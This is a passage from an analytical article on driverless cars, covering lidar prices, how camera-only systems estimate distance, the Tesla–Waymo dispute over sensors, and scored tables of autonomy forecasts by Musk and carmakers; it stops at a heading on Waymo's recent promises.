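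In 2022 Hesai began developing a $500 lidar with outside partners, including Nvidia and Bosch. It struggled to lower the price, so it began producing the lasers, receivers and drivers itself. The factories were expensive, but the ATX lidar came out at $200. Hesai's chief executive, Li Yifan, told Nikkei Asia that in-house production also gave the designers faster feedback.

Sales to robot makers then added to lidar volumes. RoboSense sold 185,500 lidars for robots in the first quarter of 2026, more than it sold for cars, and its customers included nine of the ten largest robot lawnmower makers, according to Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026). Lidar makers can use the same chip designs in both markets, so sales of lawnmower sensors help pay for car sensors.

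FleetOwner gives three reasons why American lidar makers charge more than Chinese ones: US policy shields the car industry from Chinese competition, Chinese carmakers order far more lidar, and American buyers tend to want longer range for motorway speeds. In September 2025 MicroVision had no passenger-car maker as a customer, so its $300 sensor for 2028 depended on orders it had yet to win. By that September, Geely was already quoting a lower price for long-range units in China.

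Quanergy, Innoviz and Velodyne also wrongly expected lidar to become cheap once its moving parts were removed. In 2026 the mainstream car unit still has a moving mirror, and long-range lidar without one is some way from mass production. Chips did cut the cost, as Eldada expected, but they replaced the lasers, detectors and electronics around the mirror rather than the mirror itself.

Lidar shipments are still hard to predict a few months ahead, even for the market leader. Hesai told investors to expect 800,000 to 850,000 lidars in the third quarter of 2026 and shipped 9% fewer than the bottom of that range. Fan said the car market had been weaker than the company expected at the start of the year, and several carmakers, including some of Hesai's customers, had cut their sales targets.

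## Driving with cameras alone

Musk's claim that cars do not need lidar, whatever its price, depends on software that can work out distance from camera images. In 2016 Tesla fitted its cars with eight cameras, a forward radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which measure distances of up to a few metres by timing echoes of sound. It began to drop the radar in 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. By early 2026 it was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, which answers at least part of the old question of whether a car can drive itself with cameras alone.

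### How software gets distance from images

The oldest way to recover the distances that a single image lacks uses two cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift gets smaller with distance:

*Z* = *f* × *B* ÷ *d*

Here *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels. If two cameras are 30 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 45 pixels, one at 50 metres by 9, and one at 100 metres by 4.5. If the software's measurement of the shift is off by a quarter of a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 6 centimetres at 10 metres, 1.4 metres at 50 and 5.6 metres at 100. Doubling the distance quadruples the error, whereas a lidar's error grows far more slowly.

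A single moving camera also supplies two views, from before and after it moves. A car doing 72 km/h covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, which is much more than the gap between any two cameras that fit behind a windscreen. The method works worst straight ahead. Over those 2 metres, a post 50 metres away and 1 metre to the side of the car's path shifts by little more than one pixel in the image, and a post exactly in the path only gets bigger. The method also assumes the object is standing still, so the software has to estimate a pedestrian's own movement at the same time.

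The growth can still be used to estimate when the cars will touch, though. If the image of the car ahead is 100 pixels wide and widens by 20 pixels a second, the two cars will touch in 5 seconds at their current closing speed. The calculation needs neither the distance to the car nor its true size. People probably brake partly on this cue, and it is one reason a driver doesn't need distances in metres.

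Neural networks can also learn to estimate a distance for every pixel. In training, developers may give the network lidar measurements as the right answers. Without lidar, the network estimates the distances in one frame and how far the camera moved, the software uses those estimates to redraw the frame as it should look a moment later, and the network learns from the mismatch with the real next frame. The network comes to rely on regularities such as the usual width of a car, or the fact that distant things on a flat road appear nearer the horizon, and its estimates are wrong when those regularities don't hold. A network that mistakes a 2-metre-wide van for a 1.8-metre-wide car will place it at 50 metres when it is at about 56.

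In 2022 Tesla presented its occupancy network, which combines images from every camera over several moments into one three-dimensional grid around the car. For each small cube of the grid, the network estimates the probability that something fills it and which way that something is moving. It can detect a sofa lying in the road without having to identify it, whereas an ordinary detector may miss the sofa because it looks for the classes of object in its training data. The network's output looks a lot like a lidar point cloud, but the filled cubes are inferred from pixels rather than measured from laser echoes.

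A car that drives with cameras alone may still have been developed with the help of other sensors. Luminar told investors in 2024 that Tesla had been its largest lidar customer in the first quarter of that year.

### Where the estimate fails

Two cameras, or one moving camera, can locate an object by matching visual detail between images. The blank white side of a trailer against a bright sky offers almost no detail to match, so neither method can place it well. Unfamiliar objects, reflections and pictures of roads can mislead a model that has learned to estimate distance. Glare, darkness, fog and dirt reduce the information a camera captures.

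Speed is harder still to estimate, because the software has to calculate it from distances that are themselves uncertain. Two readings taken half a second apart, each independently wrong by 1.4 metres, give a speed that is off by about 4 metres a second, or 14 km/h. Averaging over many frames reduces this error but takes time, whereas radar measures speed from a single echo.

In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance option that requires human supervision. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault, and four crashes alone don't establish a crash rate. But given the physics, one would expect cameras to have trouble in these conditions.

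These conditions are dangerous because they degrade all of the camera's information together. If dust hides a pedestrian, the software can no longer recognize the person or estimate their distance and speed, and several cameras pointing into the same dust do not help much. A second kind of sensor is valuable to the extent that it fails at different times. Suppose cameras miss one obstacle in 10,000 and lidar misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only one in 10 million. If some condition, such as very thick fog, defeats both sensors for one obstacle in 100,000, that condition accounts for nearly all the joint misses and makes them about a hundred times as common as they would be if the misses were independent.

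### The case for cameras

People drive by sight, so light alone must carry enough information to drive at a human standard. Even Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, accepts this. Many human crashes come from drink, fatigue or looking at a phone, and better eyesight would not have prevented them. This weakens the usual objection that people crash a lot. Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, puts alcohol's share of US road deaths at about a third. A system with only human-level vision could be a good deal safer than the average driver if it looked in all directions, because alcohol would not impair it.

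Using cameras alone also helps a company collect data. Cameras are cheap enough to put on every car it sells, and customers' cars encounter rare events that a small test fleet might not meet for years. Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD users worldwide by December 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026), while Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates Tesla's advantage, since most miles are uneventful and a supervised mile does not show what would have happened without supervision. Cost used to be the other main argument for cameras alone, but it is much weaker now that a lidar sells for about $200.

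In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. This is a real problem. If a car brakes whenever either sensor registers an obstacle, it will miss fewer obstacles but will brake for the false alarms of both, and unnecessary hard braking also causes crashes. If it brakes only when both register an obstacle, it will avoid most false alarms but miss any obstacle that either sensor misses. Adding a sensor can therefore make a car less safe if the software uses a crude rule to combine the readings.

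But good fusion software gives less weight to a sensor that is unreliable at that moment, so a sensor that is often useless in fog need not make the combined result worse. Musk added that conflict between sensors was why Waymo's cars could not drive on motorways, but Waymo opened motorway rides to the public that November.

### The case for a second kind of sensor

Dolgov gave the best-known recent version of this case in August 2026, in a talk at the startup investor Y Combinator. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* reports that he called cameras a reasonable choice for an assistance product, or for roughly matching a human driver. But he argued that if the goal is a car much safer than human drivers, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

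The argument against relying on cameras alone is that more training data and larger networks can reduce a car's mistakes in interpreting images, but can't recover information the cameras never captured. Dolgov gave the example of a dust storm in Phoenix, where Waymo's lidar detected a pedestrian who was barely visible to the cameras. He also said that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the last. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to whether a system will reach the highest levels of reliability. Waymo's design processes each sensor's data separately before merging the results, so a fault in one sensor or its processing need not spread to the others.

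The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it overlooks that a camera-only car can slow down or park when it detects that its view is poor, as a sensible person does. The missing sensor then makes the car less available but not less safe, since it stays off the road in a dust storm while a car with lidar carries on. A lot therefore depends on whether the software detects a poor view in time, which drivers in sudden sun glare often fail to do. Dolgov did not say at what level of safety the camera curve flattens. It might be at twice human safety or at fifty times, a difference that would matter greatly to a regulator.

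Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) goes further, stating that the data clearly show that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. Waymo's miles are excellent evidence that mixed sensors work, but they can't show that cameras alone are insufficient, because every mile was driven with mixed sensors. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the claim, since its own product competes with camera-only systems.

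Tesla's usual answer is Musk's argument about disagreeing sensors, which does not really address Dolgov's point. A rule for settling disagreements between sensors does not help a car that has only cameras when they lose sight of a pedestrian. Tesla has responded more effectively by running the service.

### Can cameras carry a driverless service?

Cars can drive with cameras alone, at least in some places. Tesla's driverless service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla said on 3 December that its robotaxi fleet had driven over 10 million autonomous miles and that more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). The Cybercab is a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals.

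Most of those miles are very recent. Carscoops gave Tesla's total as 380,000 at the start of August, and it was about 2 million on 30 September. Adding 8 million in the next nine weeks means about 125,000 miles a day, or 125 miles per car if roughly 1,000 cars did the driving, which is a plausible daily distance for a taxi. However, the active fleet could be larger or smaller than the number of Cybercabs, since Tesla also uses its Model Y and some Cybercabs may not be in service.

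Musk told the December meeting that Tesla staff move stuck vehicles remotely. He had said at an earlier shareholder meeting that Tesla could probably do this when needed, according to Teslarati, so that forecast came true. SAE does not count remote driving as automation. The service is still driverless in any useful sense if staff drive remotely for only a few minutes a week to clear a blocked lane, but not if they do it on every tenth trip. Tesla has refused to disclose the rate.

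The claim that cameras alone can never support a driverless service is wrong. Most informed critics now argue something closer to the claim that cameras cannot do it as safely as mixed sensors, and that question is still open.

Brooks was more definite on 1 January 2026, when he wrote that Tesla had put up "a facade of being operational" and was "not on a path to becoming a real service". The first claim was fair at the time, because Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still carried an employee. The second was wrong on the ordinary reading, since Tesla counts its driverless service from 22 January, three weeks later, and the service has reached eight cities and 10 million miles. It is unresolved on Brooks's stricter reading, because his definition of a self-driving car excludes one with a remote driver giving control inputs, and nobody outside Tesla can check the rate of human intervention, which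 he named as the measure that matters. His related forecast, that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the US, runs to the start of 2036.

Waymo has a similar problem with one of its ten lessons, which calls it a "false summit" to try to reach full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets the lesson as aimed at Tesla. Tesla had by then been running cars without drivers for seven months, using technology that grew out of such a system. The narrower claim that nobody can do it *safely* that way could still be true, but checking it requires crash data.

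### Were the lidar firms "doomed"?

In April 2019, Musk said that anyone relying on lidar was doomed. Many companies that relied on it did fail, including Ford and Volkswagen's venture Argo AI and General Motors' Cruise, and the lidar maker Luminar lost its independence. A forecast that most of these companies would fail would have been fairly accurate. But Musk was wrong about Hesai, a lidar maker that is now profitable, and, most importantly, about Waymo, which uses lidar and is the leading driverless service in the US. Carscoops puts Waymo's total at 220 million miles with riders and no driver.

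### The hardware in cars sold since 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware needed for full self-driving, at a safety level well above a human driver's. According to Fortune (2024), Musk promised that Tesla would send the finished software to its existing vehicles straight away.

The claim had failed in part by 2019, when Tesla released a new computer, HW3, and began fitting it to older cars whose owners had bought the self-driving option. Tesla installed HW3 until about 2023, and roughly 4 million cars with it are on the road. In April 2026 Musk conceded that HW3 cannot run FSD without supervision. Then at the December meeting he gave a new reason, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He said HW3 has about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, when the design called for about a third, and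 he blamed a component from an outside supplier in the chip's network controller.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a processor can fetch data, including the millions of numbers that make up a neural network. IT之家 estimates that HW3 fetches about 28 gigabytes a second, compared with the 68 that Tesla published in 2019 and 224 for AI4. If a computer has to read its whole network for each of 30 frames a second, the network can be no larger than about 0.9 gigabytes at the estimated HW3 speed, 2.3 at the published HW3 speed and 7.5 on AI4. Engineers can ease this limit, but not remove it, by compressing the network or keeping parts of it on the chip.

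Tesla had earlier said that HW3 fell short because self-driving needed more computing power than expected. Underestimating the computing power is a misjudgement of the problem, while a hidden fault is bad luck that hardly anyone could have predicted in 2016. Musk didn't disclose when Tesla found the fault, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shortfall it explains. It can't explain all of it, because no customer's car with the AI4 computer, which doesn't have the fault, drives unsupervised yet either.

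Either way, the 2016 claim was false for the computers. That is weak evidence about the cameras, which are the subject of the disagreement with Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, notes that Tesla skipped a highly ranked question about HW3 upgrades in October. Musk has since raised the prospect of a discount on a new car for owners who bought FSD, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026).

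### Musk's dates

Musk has forecast autonomy more often and more precisely than anyone else in the industry. This makes him easy to score and mock, but he deserves some credit for it, since many of his rivals made statements too vague to be proved wrong. The table follows the same rules as the lidar price table, with open forecasts measured up to 5 December 2026.

| Forecast made | What Musk forecast | Due | What happened | Slip ratio |
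|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015, interview with Fortune | Complete autonomy in about two years | Dec 2017 | First driverless service in January 2026; customers' cars still need supervision | 5.0 for the service; at least 5.5 for customers' cars |
| Oct 2016, call with reporters | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | Open | At least 8.4 |
| Apr 2019, Tesla's Autonomy Day | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Open | At least 4.5 |
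| Apr 2019, the same event | A car without steering wheel or pedals, probably in two years | Apr 2021 | Cybercab production in 2026 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| July 2020, Shanghai AI conference | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | End of 2020 | Open | At least 13 |
| Oct 2024, Cybercab launch | Fully autonomous Model 3 and Y trips in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Texas in January 2026; California open | 1.05 for Texas; at least 1.8 for California |
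| Oct 2024, the same event | Cybercab in production before 2027 | End of 2026 | In production | At most 1 |
| Jan 2025, earnings call | Paid rides without supervision in Austin in June | June 2025 | January 2026 | 2.4 |
| July 2025, earnings call | Service for probably half the US population | End of 2025 | Open | At least 3.1 |
| Jan 2026, Davos | Approval of FSD in Europe and China in February | Feb 2026 | Open for the EU as a whole and for China | At least 8.6 |
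| Oct 2026, earnings call | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet informative |

The ten scored forecasts have a median score of at least about 4, compared with at least 2.6 for the forecasts of lidar prices. However, both lists contain only statements that somebody remembered.

A Tesla owner named David Moss reported crossing the US at the end of 2025 without having to correct the car. This falls short of the coast-to-coast drive Musk promised, because Moss was supervising and ended in South Carolina, and Musk had said the car would even charge itself. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis fails even on the most generous reading, that he meant a million cars able to work as robotaxis after a software update, because the cars he had in mind carried HW3 or were due to get it. According to EVwire, the pay award that shareholders approved for Musk in 2025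 includes a milestone of a million robotaxis, which he has ten years to reach.

The October 2024 forecasts come from the live report by Hawkins (2024). If "trips" meant trips in customers' own cars, the Texas half of the forecast is also unresolved.

Second-hand lists can be unfair to Musk. Rinehart writes that Musk predicted in 2013 that Tesla would be making self-driving cars by 2016. Musk told the Financial Times that year that a car should be able to handle 90% of miles within three years. That is a forecast of good driver assistance, so it isn't in the table. Rinehart also recalls the 2016 video in which a Tesla seemed to drive itself. An engineer later testified to having helped stage it, but even an unstaged video would only have been a demonstration.

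Musk's forecasts from 2015 to 2020 of how soon software would master driving all have ratios above 3 in the table. In 2015 he also told Fortune that autonomy was "a much easier problem than people think it is". His manufacturing forecasts have been much more accurate. The Cybercab went into production on time. In 2017 he wanted 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December, and Fortune (2026) notes that Tesla got there the following summer, about half a year late. In January 2026 he warned that early Cybercab production would be "agonizingly slow", a realistic forecast given that the year ended with somewhat over a thousand cars in Texas. He had the same reasons to sound confident about manufacturing as about software, so incentives alone don't explain the gap. The remaining work was also easier to measure in manufacturing, because a factory manager can count the missing machines, while nobody in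 2016 could count the situations a car had yet to learn.

Forecasts since late 2024 have been more accurate, partly because they were made nearer the event. Tesla missed its Texas date by three weeks and its Austin date by under seven months. Expansion has been slower. In *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting* (2025), Molla reported that Miami, Dallas, Phoenix and Las Vegas were next for the service. At the 2026 meeting, Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as next.

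The forecast for customers' cars in 2027 deserves more doubt than the recent record suggests. Musk admitted in December that the software an owner would need to recover a stuck Cybercab isn't finished. A taxi company can employ people to rescue its cars, but a private owner whose car has no steering wheel can do little except wait.

### What would settle the safety question

Tesla's own safety report is the best evidence so far. It lists no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists from 22 January to 18 October 2026, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). At the December meeting, Musk said he knew of "zero injuries".

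The fleet had probably driven about 3 million miles by 18 October, if it grew steadily between the known totals. Rinehart quotes a study by Waymo and insurance researchers that found 2.80 crashes with a reported injury per million miles for human drivers and 0.41 for Waymo. Over 3 million miles, the human rate would produce about eight such crashes, with a far below 1% chance of none, and Waymo's rate would produce about one, with a 29% chance of none. Tesla's record therefore suggests that its service is safer than an average driver, but is too short to show whether it differs from Waymo's. If "zero injuries" holds for all 10 million miles, the record starts to favour Tesla over Waymo, since Waymo's rate would produce about four such crashes.

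That would be a startling result, but differences in definitions could easily explain it. The study covered other cities, and its count of reported injuries can include crashes in which someone else hits a stationary robotaxi. Tesla may count differently. An independent count that used one definition for both fleets would be more informative than another few million miles of driving. Tesla's more familiar statistic, that cars using FSD have a ninth of the average rate of serious crashes, doesn't help here because humans supervise those cars.

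Even with clean data, comparing the two fleets would take a while. Suppose one has 0.41 injury crashes per million miles and the other has 50% more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, each fleet would need nearly 200 million miles. Waymo has driven that far, but Tesla would need about four years at its autumn pace, or much less if it keeps growing. Deaths are rarer, at about 1.25 per 100 million miles in the US, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without one before its record alone showed that it was safer than people.

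A difference in results between the two companies wouldn't necessarily come from their sensors. Waymo also uses detailed maps and a separate safety system that checks each planned path. The fleets work in different cities and may suspend service in different weather. Suspending service in fog prevents crashes in fog, so the comparison has to include the hours each service was closed. It also has to include how often remote staff stepped in.

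In a cheaper and more direct test, a company with mixed sensors could run the best camera-only software it can build on its recordings from night, glare, fog and dust. It would then count the pedestrians and obstacles that the lidar detected but the camera software missed or detected too late for the car to stop. It would also have to count how often the software recognised that its view was poor, since a car can respond by slowing down. Waymo has the recordings to do this, but for the test to be convincing, it would have to let someone who wants camera-only driving to succeed build the software.

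## Dates for cars without drivers

Like Musk, the heads of several large carmakers, a few technology firms and a member of the US cabinet gave dates for cars without drivers. They made these forecasts between 2012 and 2017, and most of the dates fell between 2018 and 2021. Much earlier, at the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors (GM) promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, according to Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, which Brooks (2022) cites in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*. GM promised them again at the 1964 fair.

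### Twenty forecasts fixed in 2017

Most lists of these forecasts were compiled after the forecast dates had passed, which creates a selection problem. One list largely avoids this because Brooks copied it from a website, Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, onto a slide for talks on 27 March 2017. He has reprinted the slide in his scorecards, and he reports that as of 1 January 2026, eighteen of its twenty forecasts had fallen due and none had come true.

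The website gave a short summary of each forecast with its date and source, usually a press report. Nobody knew the outcomes in March 2017, so they can't have influenced which forecasts were included. The sample still isn't representative of expert opinion, because the press is more likely to report a bold date than an engineer's view that the technology is at least twenty years away. Three of the forecasts came from Ford and two from Audi. Brooks describes them as 2017 predictions by major executives, but the oldest is from December 2012, and one came from the head of an insurance institute.

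Brooks's totals have also varied, from 21 forecasts in 2021 to 23 in 2022 and 20 in 2026. He probably sometimes counts twice the three entries that have two dates each (nuTonomy, Baidu and Musk). If so, the website's entries fit his totals, and the twenty run from Continental's forecast of 2012 to Audi's of January 2017, leaving out a second entry each for Musk and Nissan.

The table scores seventeen of the eighteen forecasts whose dates have passed. It omits Musk's September 2015 forecast that a fully autonomous Tesla would be ready by 2018, which fails on any reading. The strict reading requires what the audience would have pictured: a self-driving car from the speaker's company or, if the speaker was talking about the whole industry, self-driving cars that ordinary people could buy or use widely. On the lenient reading, a taxi service in one place, with remote assistance, is enough, and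 for forecasts about the industry it can be anyone's.

On the lenient reading, the most important event came in October 2020, when Waymo opened its service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to the public with no human driver in the car. According to Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of that year, and remote staff still oversaw the cars.

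| Forecast made | Speaker and claim | Due | Strict | Lenient | Slip ratio (strict; lenient if it happened) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2012 | Continental: fully autonomous driving available | 2025 | Miss | Miss | At least 1.0 |
| Aug 2013 | Palmer, Nissan: fully autonomous cars for consumers, in city traffic | 2020 | Miss | Miss | At least 1.6 |
| Jan 2014 | Zetsche, Daimler: fully autonomous vehicles "could" be on the market | 2025 | Miss | Hit | At least 1.0; 0.6 |
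| Oct 2014 | Epple, Jaguar Land Rover: its own fully autonomous cars | 2024 | Miss | Miss | At least 1.1 |
| Oct 2014 | Moser, Audi: next A8 drives itself with full autonomy | 2017 | Miss | Miss | At least 3.5 |
| Feb 2015 | Fields, Ford: fully autonomous vehicles on the market, perhaps not Ford's | 2020 | Miss | Hit | At least 1.8; 0.96 |
| Sept 2015 | Foxx, US Transport Secretary: driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | Miss | Hit | At least 1.0; 0.7 |
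| Oct 2015 | Toyota: first models able to drive themselves on highways | 2020 | Miss | Near miss | At least 1.9; 1.05 |
| Jan 2016 | Ng, Baidu: large number of self-driving cars on the road | 2019 | Miss | Miss | At least 2.5 |
| Feb 2016 | Nair, Ford: Level 4 vehicles on the market | 2020 | Miss | Hit | At least 2.0; 0.95 |
| Apr 2016 | Jungwirth, Volkswagen: first self-driving cars on the market, perhaps not Volkswagen's | 2019 | Miss | Near miss | At least 2.6; 1.2 |
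| May 2016 | Holman, GM: most of the industry expects self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Miss | Hit | At least 2.0; 0.95 |
| May 2016 | Krueger, BMW: self-driving electric iNext | 2021 | Miss | Miss | At least 1.7 |
| Aug 2016 | Fields, Ford: cars without steering wheel or pedals for taxi fleets | 2021 | Miss | Miss | At least 1.7 |
| Aug 2016 | Delphi and Mobileye: Level 4 system for carmakers to buy | 2019 | Miss | Miss | At least 2.7 |
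| Aug 2016 | nuTonomy: self-driving taxis in Singapore, ten cities by 2020 | 2018 | Miss | Miss | At least 3.9 |
| Jan 2017 | Keogh, Audi: an Audi that really drives itself | 2020 | Miss | Miss | At least 2.2 |

The lower bounds are calculated up to 1 January 2026, when Brooks last checked. Two forecasts aren't due yet. Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, expected its fleet to be driverless by 2030, and Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute predicted that truly autonomous cars would arrive on US roads between 2028 and 2032.

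Brooks's "none" is therefore correct on the strict reading, while the lenient reading gives five hits out of eighteen. If each "will" meant 90%, the strict Brier score is 0.81, the worst possible for 90% forecasts. The lenient score is (13 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.01) ÷ 18 = 0.59, more than twice the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. If "will" meant only 70%, the scores are 0.49 and 0.38, which are still worse than 0.25.

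Under the most generous reading, which uses the same rule as for lidar prices, any company's service could fulfil a forecast, even one about a particular carmaker. Twelve of the eighteen forecasts would then be hits, and the score would be 0.28, about the same as for tossing a coin.

The five hits are also weak evidence of foresight. Three count only because Waymo opened in October 2020, less than three months before their deadline. Foxx's counts only if "all over the world" means the US and China. Zetsche said only "could", which earns no credit. The eighteen forecasts are also not independent evidence, since all the speakers were betting on roughly the same technology.

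The carmakers' median slip ratio is at least about 2 on the strict reading, compared with at least 4 for Musk's forecasts. Musk's ratio is higher partly because some of his deadlines were only months away, while carmakers mostly gave themselves four years or more.

### Forecasts from outside the list

The next table adds several of the best-known forecasts that aren't among the twenty. Open forecasts are measured to 5 December 2026. These forecasts were chosen with hindsight, so they can't be used to compute a success rate.

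| Forecast made | Speaker and claim | Due | What happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: driverless cars on the market | 2018 | Public rides in October 2020; no car on sale | 1.3 for rides; at least 2.2 for sale |
| Oct 2012 | Justin Rattner, Intel: driverless cars available | 2022 | Public rides in October 2020 | 0.8 for rides; at least 1.3 for sale |
| Mar 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google: his son won't need a driving licence | Late 2019 | A goal, not met | At least 2.6 |
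| Dec 2015 | Wang Jing, Baidu: self-driving vehicles on the road in three years | 2018 | Minibuses for parks in 2018; driverless city taxis in August 2022 | About 1 or 2.2 |
| July 2016 | Volvo: a car that drives itself on the highway | 2021 | A stated ambition, not met | At least 1.9 |
| Sept 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Open | At least 1.9 |
| June 2017 | Honda: Level 3 car | 2020 | On lease in Japan in March 2021 | 1.05 |
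| Oct 2017 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia: fully autonomous cars on the road in at most four years | Oct 2021 | Public rides in October 2020 | 0.7 for rides; at least 2.2 for sale |
| Nov 2017 | GM: driverless taxi service at scale in large cities | 2019 | Cruise's paid rides in San Francisco, June 2022; never at scale | 2.2; at least 4.3 at scale |

Later accounts made Brin's forecast more ambitious. When California's governor signed the state's self-driving law in September 2012, Brin said that one could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the technology. The Driverless Future summary turned this into a forecast that the cars would be on the market no later than 2018. According to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*, he promised self-driving cars "available to everyone in five years". In 2017, Google began giving selected members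 of the public rides in Phoenix, with a safety driver in the car. This arguably fulfilled the forecast as Brin worded it, but neither of the later versions.

Urmson, who then led Google's project, told a TED audience that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. This was a statement of intent, made with a joke, so it counts as a goal, though writers often quote it as a failed prediction.

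Companies differed more in what they meant by "autonomous" than in the dates they forecast. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* listed some of their definitions in March 2017. Toyota meant getting on and off the highway and changing lanes without driver input. Nissan meant driving through busy city junctions, and Ford meant a high-volume Level 4 vehicle in commercial operation. Toyota missed its target by about three months, releasing a highway system in Japan in April 2021 that the driver had to supervise. Ford's target was harder, and the company missed it altogether.

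Honda's forecast was almost as modest and accurate as Toyota's. Its Level 3 system drove only in slow expressway traffic, and Honda leased just 100 of the cars. Forecasts about cars that still needed a human driver seem to have been far more accurate than forecasts about cars that didn't, although two near misses are weak evidence.

The accounting firm BDO averaged the industry's predictions in 2018. Robotics and Automation News' *New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive* (2018) gives the carmakers' average, with absurd precision, as about 2 am on 11 June 2021, and that of ride-hailing firms and suppliers as March 2020. Waymo's opening fell between the two dates. The industry's average was a good forecast of the first driverless service anywhere, but it was useless for predicting when the industry's members would have a product, since nearly all of them gave up or postponed.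 Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, notes that Daimler's new chief executive announced a "reality check" on self-driving cars in November 2019. Uber gave away its self-driving unit in December 2020, along with $400 million in cash.

### What held the cars back

Cars drove themselves impressively in demonstrations years before anyone could run a service, and the gap had several causes.

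Engineers mentioned rare situations more than any other obstacle. An article in The Conversation lists weather, wildlife crossing the road and highway construction as examples, and estimates that the technology was about 80% developed in 2023, with the last 20% getting steadily harder. But in the 2010s the cars also had trouble with ordinary driving. Brown, in *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving*, cites a 2018 report that Waymo's cars struggled to turn left on faster roads. Brooks argued in 2021 that some "pretty common aspects of normal driving" had been enough to delay driverless cars, even without the really unusual situations.

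One hard case occurred outside Brooks's house in November 2025, when a FedEx driver was unloading a delivery for him from a lorry on a steep, narrow street. The nine-foot load stuck out past the lorry's side. An empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked at it until it stopped or backed up. He judged that the car had not seen the FedEx driver. He writes that any human would have understood that the lorry was going to leave uphill, and would have turned around. Detecting the load is a job for sensors and perception, but expecting the lorry to leave uphill takes some knowledge of how deliveries work, which better lidar doesn't supply.

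Even a company that had solved the hard cases would have needed to drive many miles to show it. Officially, this is why GM's plan for 2019 failed. Emerj, an AI research firm, quotes Dan Ammann, then head of GM's subsidiary Cruise, as saying that a driverless service in San Francisco would not start that year because it required significantly more "testing and validation miles". A forecaster working from a successful demonstration can easily overlook this stage, because the car doesn't visibly improve during it.

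The cost of the cars mattered too. In 2018 Shaoshan Liu, chairman of the robotics firm PerceptIn, told Brown that an autonomous car cost $500,000 to $1 million to build. If such a car lasted five years and gave 125 rides a week, about what a Waymo car gives now, the vehicle alone would cost $15 to $31 a ride. Figures from Sacra, which researches private companies, imply that Waymo took in about $12 a ride at the end of 2025. At that rate, a company with perfect software in 2018 would still have lost money on every trip. Waymo's parent reports results for Waymo and some smaller ventures together, and this division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

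Permits probably explain less about why driverless cars were late than company heads suggested. They did delay particular designs. GM asked the US government for clearance to build cars without parts such as steering wheels, and Emerj reported that officials would not decide until at least 2020. California approved its first driverless taxi services only in 2022. But Arizona had allowed cars with nobody inside since 2018, and two years later only Waymo was carrying the public there without a driver. If permits had been the main obstacle, several companies would have started services in Phoenix.

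In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The Cruise car's software misclassified the impact as one from the side, so the car pulled over to the kerb, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. This was a failure of perception in the narrow sense, because the software detected a collision but not the person under the car.

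Brooks says Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM halted operations, then closed the service for good in December 2024. A year before the crash, Cruise was running 100 robotaxis in San Francisco and planning for 5,000. A forecaster could not have known about this crash, but could have known that one bad crash, handled badly, could close a young service with a few hundred cars. Ford and Volkswagen had shut down Argo AI without any such event because they preferred to spend the money on driver assistance.

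### Waymo's recent promises

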